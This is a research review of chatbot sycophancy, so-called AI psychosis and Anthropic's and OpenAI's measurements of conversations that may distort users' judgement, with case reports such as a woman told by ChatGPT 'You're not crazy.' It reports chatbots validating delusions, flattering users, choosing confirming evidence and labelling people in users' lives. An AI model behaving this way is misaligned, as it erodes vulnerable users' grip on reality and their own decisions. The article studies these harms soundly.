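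Their chatbot is unrealistic too. It responds only to the user's latest opinion, whereas Mehta and colleagues found that in real logs the strongest influence on a chatbot's delusional messages was its own earlier ones. It also doesn't adapt to informed users, but keeps choosing the reports that would convince a naive one. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, analyse a company that can adapt. The company wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who sometimes check its answers. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to shift some answers towards what users already believe. Checking whatever sounds wrong is a natural way to be careful, but it could therefore encourage sycophancy.

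A single yes-or-no fact also poorly represents what happened to people like Brooks. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that such models treat the danger as particular beliefs becoming entrenched, when a user may be losing touch with the world she shares with other people. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits symptoms such as withdrawing from friends. The model also leaves out the consequences of holding a belief. A man who has written to the National Security Agency about his discovery has a reason to hope it is real.

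### What the user passes on

Konigsberg extended the model by having the user then talk to a friend for ten rounds. The user honestly reported evidence as she now expected it to look, and the friend took her reports at face value. If the user's chatbot was always sycophantic and free to invent reports, the friend ended up 11.4 percentage points less confident of the truth than if the chatbot had been impartial. Limiting the chatbot to true reports cut the difference to 1.6 points.

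Informed users almost never spiralled, but their friends still ended up 9.8 points less confident than they would have been with an impartial chatbot. Konigsberg concludes that vigilant users protect themselves but still spread the chatbot's bias. The numbers support a milder reading. In a calculation using the same settings, a friend who started at 50 per cent would reach about 62 per cent if the user's chatbot were impartial. Ten or eleven points less leaves her roughly where she began. An informed user with a useless chatbot learns almost nothing from it, so she has almost nothing to pass on. Her friend is worse off than with a good source, but this isn't contagion in the usual sense.

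### Tests with people

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) developed a similar theory and tested it on 557 people. Participants had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6, which was that all the numbers were even. They told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were of it, saw another sequence that fitted the rule, and guessed again, for three rounds. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the real rule.

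| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot told to give examples that fit the user's guess closely resembles the truthful sycophant, since all its examples were genuine. People who used it became more confident, although fewer than one in ten had found the rule. Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect without any instruction to confirm guesses. A fifth chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule, slightly more than with the ordinary one. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the praise.

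The experiment supports the idea that people don't allow enough for the way a chatbot selects evidence. It is weaker evidence about spirals, because confidence rose by only a few points over three rounds and people have little at stake in a number puzzle. More people dropped out before giving a final rating when the sequences were random (16.1 per cent) than when they fitted the guess (1.8 per cent), which may have distorted the comparison of confidence.

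Batista and Griffiths also give a reason to be careful about estimates of how sycophantic real chatbots are. Chandra and colleagues put the rate at 50 to 70 per cent, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that chatbots in those tests behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent.

The strongest evidence against the model is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to an ordinary chatbot than those who had no chat. This happened even though the chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Under the model, naive users of the truthful sycophant should move apart. By calculation, two users who start out 60 and 40 per cent sure of the falsehood would on average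 go from 20 points apart to 21 after one round, whereas an impartial chatbot would bring them to 19.

If people discount flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann think, they are more like the informed user. A second chatbot, told to be even more sycophantic, brought people's views together less than the first, but didn't leave them further apart than having no chat. People who used AI less than once a week also converged less, which would make sense if they were more naive about it. But the conversations were short, lasting about three minutes and averaging nine messages, counting both sides. In the model, even the unluckiest user needs twelve rounds to reach 99 per cent confidence, and Brooks talked to ChatGPT for three weeks.

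## How often do ordinary conversations put users' judgement at risk?

Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who had already reported harm, so those logs can't show how often chatbots distort people's judgement in everyday use. Measuring that requires a sample of ordinary conversations, and chatbot companies hold nearly all of these conversations. The largest published study, Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. It measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not harm follows.

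### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The paper's example is a man deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort his beliefs by convincing him that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Even if he knows what is in the forest, the chatbot could distort his value judgement by pressuring him to put economic needs first when he really cares more about the forest. Or he might have the facts right and know what he values, but be short of time and ask the chatbot to draft his public comment. If the comment misstates his position, the chatbot has distorted his action.

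The standard is the person's own values, so a chatbot does the same kind of damage if it talks someone who cares most about jobs into defending the forest. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on those values, so giving up navigation by the stars for GPS doesn't count.

Nobody can tell a person's real values from a transcript, so the researchers graded the potential for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the grade depends mostly on what the chatbot does, and confirming a delusion is graded severe. For value judgements and actions, it depends largely on how much of the judgement or decision the user hands over, so a conversation can count even if the advice is good. The paper's example of mild action distortion potential is a user asking "should I send this now?", as the woman with the angry message might. The severe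 grade here is for users who hand over many decisions in several parts of their lives.

The researchers also graded four amplifying factors, which don't distort anything by themselves but might make distortion likelier:

- authority projection, or treating the chatbot as a superior whose word is final
- attachment, such as treating it as a romantic partner
- reliance and dependency, meaning that the user struggles to get through the day without it
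- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, a bereavement or isolation

Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were more severe. But the same model graded both from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation may have raised both grades.

### How the grading worked

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of the 1.5 million. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each of these on all seven scales. Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that distortion had happened. It then wrote short descriptions of the conversations, and software grouped similar ones. No researcher read the conversations themselves.

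To check the grades, one person labelled 50 other conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74 per cent of them exactly and came within one level on 96 per cent. Coming within one level is fairly easy, because a grader that always answered "mild" would do so for every rating except the severe ones. In a separate check, the screening model excluded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the larger model would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale.

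Even a good grader can badly miscount rare events. The study found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140. If Claude Opus 4.5 had wrongly given that grade to 1 per cent of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would have made about 1,100 errors, nearly as many as the total the study found. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule out that error rate. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

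### What the study found

The table converts the main rates into counts, using some rounded rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The last column assumes, as the paper does, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations in the sample | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 | 76,000 |
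| Severe potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 | 48,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 | 17,000 |
| Severe vulnerability | 1 in 330 | 4,500 | 300,000 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 | 48,000 |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% | 270 | 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues call 100 million conservative, because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. But the rates come from conversations with Claude, and the researchers expect other chatbots to differ. About 40 per cent of the conversations involved software development, where the rate of moderate or severe potential was less than 1 per cent. The rate was roughly 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent in those about health or society and culture. A chatbot that people use mainly to talk about their lives would probably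 have a higher overall rate.

When Claude distorted a user's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user, and it rarely made things up. These distortions were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, which a chatbot is poorly placed to know. In cases involving value judgements, Claude often labelled people in the user's life, for example calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases involving actions, it wrote complete messages for users to send, sometimes telling them to wait three or four hours first. Users mostly asked for all this and rarely pushed back, although they pushed back more often over actions than over value judgements.

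These patterns are less reliable than the rates in the table because they are based on the written descriptions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, as the rates in the table do.

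Sharma and colleagues identified actual distortion from what users said in the conversation. Some users told Claude "you've opened my eyes" and reported ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they regretted it at once. The study found no signs of actually distorted value judgements, which would be hard to spot in a transcript. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but they had only a handful of real examples to check this part of the grading against, so false alarms could also have pushed the figures up.

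### The rise during 2025, and the thumbs-up

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over that year, with a sharp rise around June, though their share stayed below 10 per cent.

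The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The rate could also rise just because better models draw fewer complaints. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 risky ones and 500 complaints about simple failures. If the next model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, the risky share rises from 5 to 6.7 per cent.

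Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general. This held for all three kinds of distortion and in every subject area. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they did not know it was false. Ratings were below average where an action seemed to have gone wrong, which is to be expected because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases.

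The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. They still suggest a risk for any company that trains on thumbs-up data, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic update. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Picking the replies that the model scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more common, as the users' ratings might have suggested, but it did not make them much rarer either.

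### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users, rather than how many conversations, show three kinds of sign in a given week. The counts below assume 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
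| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At unchanged rates, that would mean 630,000 people in the first row and 1.35 million in each of the others. But the rates may well have changed, and OpenAI warned that its later estimates might not be comparable with those in the table.

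Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.15 per cent of users "express suicidal intent", whereas OpenAI had written more cautiously of indicators of *potential* planning or intent. That caution is justified because OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and real cases are so rare that the false alarms could outnumber them. OpenAI's post does not give its system's error rate.

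### Conversations, users and patients

Anthropic's 0.076 per cent and OpenAI's 0.07 per cent are not comparable, because the companies measured different signs and Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted users. The same rate per conversation can correspond to very different rates per user. If a million users averaged ten conversations a week, then at Anthropic's rate 7,600 of those ten million conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. If each came from a different person, 0.76 per cent of users would be affected. If a few people had 40 such conversations each, only 190 people would be affected, or 0.019 per cent.

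OpenAI's figure of 0.07 per cent is for users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Over a year, the share would still be 0.07 per cent if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.6 per cent if they were different people each week.

A patient is different again. A clinician who diagnoses psychosis examines the person and asks how long the symptoms have lasted and whether drugs or another illness could explain them. OpenAI's system has only what the person typed. It could flag a man who has been ill for twenty years and mentions his voices to ChatGPT, though ChatGPT had nothing to do with his illness. It might miss someone like Allan Brooks, whose messages were mostly about mathematics. (Hospital and patient-record studies start from the patients and look for the chatbot.)

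These rates don't show how many people chatbots have harmed. To estimate that, a researcher would have to know what happened to the users afterwards and what would have happened without the chatbot. Some users turned to a chatbot because they were already in a crisis, and it may have helped them.

### Who does the grading

In Anthropic's study, one Claude model graded conversations with other Claude models. If Claude tends to mistake flattery for kindness, it may make the same mistake when grading. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, and two of the paper's four authors worked there.

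The grading errors don't necessarily favour Anthropic. Its appendix reports that Claude tends to name a problem, however minor, when asked to look for one. The authority scale was meant to catch users who submit to the chatbot, but it also flagged many who made the chatbot submit to them, for example by having it call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues reported this mistake themselves, along with several findings unfavourable to Anthropic, and published their grading instructions so that others can reuse them.

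Human graders would not settle every case, since OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. There are also too many conversations for people to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. But people outside the company could grade a few thousand conversations, with the users' consent, enough to show how often the model's "severe" ratings are wrong.

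Anthropic has taken a step towards outside access with a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used about 250,000 conversations to study their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). They were free to publish results that the company disliked. The Stanford team found that users handed over consequential work in more than half of the conversations it studied, but also that in nearly three-quarters the user set the direction, usually adapting what Claude produced. The second finding helps balance the results of a study that was designed to look for users giving up their judgement.

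Claude still read the conversations, though, and the teams saw only totals and summaries. A badly worded question could therefore produce misleading categories without anyone noticing, and Anthropic withheld one set of the Oxford results because it suspected this had happened. Each team also got a fresh random sample, so none could follow one person from week to week. If researchers could follow individual users, they could turn rates per conversation into rates per user and see whether mild cases become severe. If they could also interview the users, they could ask the man with the forest whether the comment he sent was what he meant. If other companies let them apply the same grading instructions to their chatbots' conversations, they could find out whether Claude is typical.

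Governments can compel companies to hand over data that researchers can only request. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that several American states had subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. But investigators usually ask for evidence of particular harms, so the data they receive is unlikely to be a random sample of conversations.

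## Do chatbots cause psychosis, or worsen it in people already at risk?

Chatbots can probably worsen psychosis in people who are ill or becoming ill, but nobody has shown that they start it in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Causation is hard to show partly because heavy chatbot use may itself be a symptom. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a trainee psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and the same could be true of long nights with a chatbot.

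Someone who blames a chatbot for a psychosis may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim about the chatbot | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It started a psychosis that would not otherwise have occurred | Over many years, more people fall ill among users than among similar people who don't use chatbots |
| It brought a psychosis forward | Users fall ill younger, but no more of them fall ill in the end |
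| It worsened a psychosis already under way | Patients who use chatbots have longer or more severe episodes than equally ill patients who don't, or recover faster when they stop |
| It merely became the subject of the delusion | More patients have delusions about AI, but psychosis is no more common, early or severe than before |

Even if chatbots trigger psychosis only in people already at risk, they could still be its cause, just as peanuts cause fatal allergic reactions only in people who are allergic to them. So we can't tell from a patient's risk factors alone whether he would have fallen ill without the chatbot. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but this leaves open how often it happens in people who have one.

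### Patient records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee checked their records after more patients began arriving with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched for words related to AI in the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes, discarded chance matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

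| | "AI psychosis" (chatbot use that worsened psychosis) | Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | Harmless chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
| Previous psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 79% | 82% |
| History of psychiatric medication | 89% | 86% | 94% |

The 28 patients with "AI psychosis" make up 0.013 per cent of the 215,712 in the search. Bergson and colleagues don't report how many of the 215,712 had a psychotic disorder, so the rate among those patients is higher by an unknown amount. They write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 per cent for ChatGPT's weekly users, but neither figure confirms the other, because OpenAI's is five times as high, covers one week instead of more than three years, and describes users in general instead of psychiatric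 patients.

The study's main finding is that patients with "AI psychosis" were much more likely to be in a first episode. The notes recorded chatbot use by 20 first-episode patients, and the researchers classed it as harmful in 17 of them, compared with 11 of the 25 other patients with recorded use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. This is plausible, but doctors' note-taking could produce the same pattern. A doctor who meets a newly ill patient asks what has changed in his life, and will probably write down his chatbot use if it seems connected to his illness. If she has treated a patient for years, she may also record harmless use, such as getting recipes from ChatGPT.

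Some patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, which suggests that people can develop such delusions without talking to a chatbot. However, some of these patients may have used chatbots without telling their doctors.

The researchers also judged the chatbot's role in each of the 28 cases. In 18 cases (64 per cent) they called it an amplifier, meaning it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it was the object of the delusion. In three it was a catalyst, meaning it set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category.

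These judgements are only weak evidence that chatbots rarely start psychosis. With so few patients, the true share of cases in which the chatbot was a catalyst could be from about 4 to 27 per cent. The definition of a catalyst covers only people who were previously healthy, so someone with depression whose first psychosis came from a chatbot might not qualify. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, though doctors may have prescribed some of it for the same episode. Nobody has validated the rating system clinically, and the two raters disagreed on about one case in six.

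The study can't establish that chatbots worsen psychosis either. The researchers put patients in the "AI psychosis" group because their notes linked chatbot use to worsening, so they assumed the effect from the start. To test it, they would have needed to compare these patients with equally ill patients who did not use chatbots. The study also covers only one hospital system, and patients elsewhere may use chatbots differently.

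Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That is a little over half of the search period, so cases became more frequent. But more people were also using chatbots by then, and more doctors had heard of "AI psychosis".

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, had already searched a comparable set of records with Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen, covering nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of these patients, mainly by worsening delusions. This is about one patient in 1,400, but the count also includes suicidal thoughts, mania and eating disorders, so we can't compare it directly with the Vanderbilt rate.

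Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what doctors had written down. It probably did miss many cases. If Vanderbilt's doctors had recorded only one case in ten, the true number there would be 280, or about one patient in 770. Under-recording makes such cases seem rarer than they are, but it has no bearing on whether the chatbot caused them. Doctors have even less reason to record that a patient uses a chatbot without trouble.

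Østergaard argues that we know enough to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. This is sensible as a precaution, but to estimate the size of the risk, researchers would need to know how many of these patients use chatbots without harm and how many benefit. The Danish records also included patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

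### Who seeks out chatbots

If people who are becoming psychotic turn to chatbots more, heavy use and symptoms will occur together even if chatbots do no harm. Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, looked for this association among Americans aged 18 to 25, the age group in which psychosis most often begins. In July 2025 they gave 952 people a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and the distress they caused, and classed those who scored 20 or more as at elevated risk. The elevated-risk group was no more likely than the rest to have tried AI, but those in it who had tried AI used it differently.

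| | Elevated risk (241 users) | Low risk (605 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| See AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| See AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Agree that AI tells them things only they can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| Agree that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

A high score on the questionnaire is not a diagnosis. More than a quarter of the sample scored 20 or more, a far larger share than will ever develop psychosis. The last two rows are less informative than they look, because people who report strange experiences in general will tend to report them with AI too. Some of the other statements could be ordinary opinions. For example, 14.7 per cent of the low-risk group agreed that AI is basically an attempt by powerful people to control the world.

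The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. It also can't show whether the conversations did harm. Buck and Maheux note that a chatbot might help someone by gently questioning a belief or encouraging them to see a doctor. A better study would follow the same people for several years and test whether heavy users worsen more than people who started with the same symptoms but used chatbots less.

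*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic drug. Six weeks later he had improved only a little, and he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His psychosis came before this change, so the chatbot can't have started it, but it may have made the illness harder to treat. A person can turn to a chatbot because he is ill and then get worse because of what it tells him.

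### What happened to Ms. A

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman whose psychosis seemed to begin during a conversation with ChatGPT. The team treated her and had her chat logs. The woman, called Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic before. She had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant.

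After 36 hours without sleep while on call, Ms. A began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night with the chatbot, giving it details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and said that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she became convinced that she could reach him, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

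Hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated, her speech was pressured, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her brother. The delusions disappeared with antipsychotic treatment, and she went home after a week. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, which had moved to GPT-5 and which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother and spent three more days in hospital.

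Pierre and colleagues give arguments on both sides. Her second episode developed largely without encouragement from the chatbot, which suggests that its part in the first may have been coincidental. She was also short of sleep and taking a stimulant both times. Yet the logs from the first night show that ChatGPT, as well as being the subject of her delusion, supplied some of the ideas and reassured her when she might have doubted them.

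The second episode is an imperfect test of what would have happened without encouragement. A belief that has formed once may need less support to return, and she had also stopped taking the drug that had helped her. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause. The case makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but no single case can show whether she would have become psychotic that week without it.

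Other case reports have similar complications. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode itself to drugs.

Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It told her that someone she liked felt the same way, and its replies to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur, but also a fever, a racing heart and fluctuating confusion, after a week without sleep. Doctors looked for physical causes, since fever and confusion can point to an illness that would cause psychosis with or without a chatbot.

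Case reports are still useful for finding out what might be happening. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard proposes them as the first of three lines of research. But they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because doctors write up the cases in which the chatbot stood out.

### Rival explanations

Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, his hypothesis is that the conversations seem realistic, while the technology is complicated enough to leave room for paranoia. A user who feels that somebody is there, but doesn't understand how the program works, may come up with a paranoid explanation. The part about not understanding the technology doesn't fit Ms. A well, since Pierre and colleagues report that she had a firm understanding of language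 models.

Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, led from King's College London, emphasise how a chatbot and user may build a delusion together. *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, their paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, calls this "delusion co-creation". They examined 17 cases from news articles (described in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). The users believed that they had a spiritual mission or had found a hidden truth, that the AI was sentient or godlike, or that it loved them. Some had begun with practical tasks and gradually become fixated. The same themes appear in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. However, journalists tend to choose dramatic cases and usually can't take a full psychiatric history. Morrin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a chatbot can cause lasting psychosis in someone with no history and no unusual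 risk.

Augustin and colleagues offer a more detailed mechanism, the "amplification spiral". According to Futurism, it combines three measurable features of chatbots. The chatbot adopts the user's way of speaking, which builds trust much as it does between people. It also tailors content to the user and agrees with them. A man who writes about signs and missions therefore gets fluent replies about them in his own vocabulary, and he may take these replies as proof that someone else sees the same things.

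The evidence for the three features is uneven. Experiments on sycophancy show that a chatbot's agreement can make people more confident, but in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a chatbot information about the user made it only slightly more persuasive. The participants were from the general public, and personalisation may have more effect on people who already suspect that messages are meant specifically for them.

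In the Vanderbilt study, Bergson and colleagues classified no cases as "coauthor", their category for chatbots that develop a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. This doesn't rule out chatbots helping to write delusions, because the researchers were reading doctors' notes. A doctor might note that a patient believes he has a mission and that ChatGPT agrees, but would seldom note which of them first mentioned the mission. Researchers need the conversation itself to tell whether the chatbot was an amplifier or a coauthor. Sarma's group at UCSF is now asking patients to send in their chat logs and comparing these with what doctors know about the patients' mental health.

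Sceptics think that much of this is an old pattern with new content. *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, by Kasper Møller Nielsen and Lucy Osler, calls it "old wine in new bottles", a phrase that psychiatrists used in 2003 about delusions involving the internet. In 1810 a doctor described his patient James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an air loom was influencing him. In 1885 a psychiatrist wrote about a patient who believed that people were tormenting him with a machine that put pictures in his head. The psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described such beliefs in a 1919 paper on the "influencing machine". By the early 2000s, psychiatrists were discussing whether a patient who felt that he was a webcam had a new form of psychosis.

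Nielsen and Osler distinguish the content of a delusion from its form. A person who believes he is being persecuted may blame Jesuits, a loom or a chatbot, depending on what he has heard of, but the form of the delusion is still persecution. The same form occurs in illnesses that need different treatment, such as schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease. Grouping patients because their delusions involve AI could therefore obscure which illness they have.

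This is a good argument against treating "AI psychosis" as a new disease, but a weaker one against the claim that chatbots make psychosis worse. The air loom existed only in Matthews's mind and could not answer his questions, but ChatGPT told Ms. A that she wasn't crazy. Nielsen and Osler accept that this difference matters, because a chatbot's agreement can make users feel that they still share a reality with other people even as they lose touch with it.

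Some psychiatrists compare chatbot-related delusions to *folie à deux*, in which a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone close to them. Nielsen and Osler object that a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. They hypothesize that many reported cases resemble brief psychotic episodes, which come on suddenly and clear up within weeks. If so, some patients who recovered after giving up the chatbot may have recovered just as soon without doing so.

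### Has psychosis become more common?

Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis by themselves, we might expect much higher rates of it, given how many people use them. But they give no figures for new cases before and after chatbots became popular, and even good figures could easily miss a small effect.

Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year, and that chatbots cause one more case per 100,000. A region of a million people would have 310 new cases instead of 300, but the yearly count would vary by about 17 in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice the increase. A country of 60 million would have 600 extra cases on top of 18,000, which is too many to be explained by chance, but a change in drug use or in how doctors record diagnoses could hide or produce a 3 per cent rise. A stable total would therefore be evidence against a large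 effect, such as a doubling of new cases, but it would not rule out chatbots causing 600 cases a year.

Totals would be even less informative about the other claims. If chatbots only make psychosis start earlier, new cases would rise for a while and later fall back. If chatbots only worsen existing psychosis, the number of new cases wouldn't change, and researchers would have to look at how long patients stay in hospital or how often they relapse.

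### Who seems most vulnerable

Many of the patients in these cases had an earlier psychiatric condition or were in the first stage of a psychosis. Some had taken stimulants or other drugs, such as cannabis in Allan Brooks's case. Others were bereaved, isolated or already inclined to mystical ideas, as Ms. A said she was. Pierre and colleagues add two warning signs in how people use the chatbot: immersion, or talking to it at the expense of other people, and deification, or treating it as a superhuman intelligence.

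Most of these are risk factors for psychosis whether or not someone uses a chatbot, so finding them among chatbot users doesn't show that chatbots make these factors more dangerous. Bergson and colleagues found no significant difference in psychiatric history between patients whose chatbot use seemed to worsen their psychosis and those whose use was harmless, but the groups were small. Isolation and immersion are also hard to interpret, because people often withdraw from others as they become psychotic.

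Lost sleep could be both a cause and a result of mania. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, and a chatbot will keep answering them at hours when a friend would be asleep. Losing more sleep can then make the mania worse. A chatbot could therefore contribute to an episode just by keeping its user awake, even if it never flattered them.

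## Which interface designs help people keep their own judgement?

Most designs meant to protect a user's judgement make a chatbot's answer slower to arrive or harder to accept without thinking. A design improves appropriate reliance if it widens the gap between the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, this gap was only 13 percentage points. The gap is a better measure than how seldom people follow the chatbot, because a design that made people reject every answer would score perfectly on the second measure. If a design just makes people accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike, whether they benefit depends on how often the chatbot is right.

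Suppose the woman with the angry message asks a chatbot why her friend repeated the secret, and whether to mention the reason in her message. An ordinary chatbot might reply that it was probably envy and supply a draft that says so. She knows her friend much better than the chatbot does, and the theory is wrong. Three designs would handle her request differently:

| Design | What the chatbot does | What she has to do |
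|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Shows nothing until she has typed her own explanation, then suggests envy | Recall what she knows about her friend, then choose between two explanations |
| Stated uncertainty | Replies that it isn't sure, having heard only her side, but that it may have been envy | Decide how much the doubt matters and how to settle it |
| Questions | Asks whether her friend has ever seemed envious, and what the friend would say if asked | Work out an explanation and write the message herself |

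### Answering before the chatbot does

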